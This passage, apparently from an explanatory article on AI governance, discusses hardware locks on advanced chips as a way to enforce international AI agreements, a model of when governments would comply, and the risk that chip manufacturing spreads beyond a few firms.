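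A government that makes its own chips could also leave out the lock. Petrie and colleagues use a simple model to work out when governments would keep to an agreement anyway. In the model, a government is better off complying if it sees at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without an agreement, doesn't value winning the race for dominance much more than keeping the current balance of power, and expects other countries to notice cheating quickly enough to limit its chance of winning to 75%. These numbers are assumptions about what governments believe, and a government that sees little danger in AI would have more reason to cheat.

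The plan also depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. Ansari warns that this may not last, especially as China invests in its own industry. If other manufacturers catch up before the locks are ready, governments will have to persuade many more companies and countries to install them.
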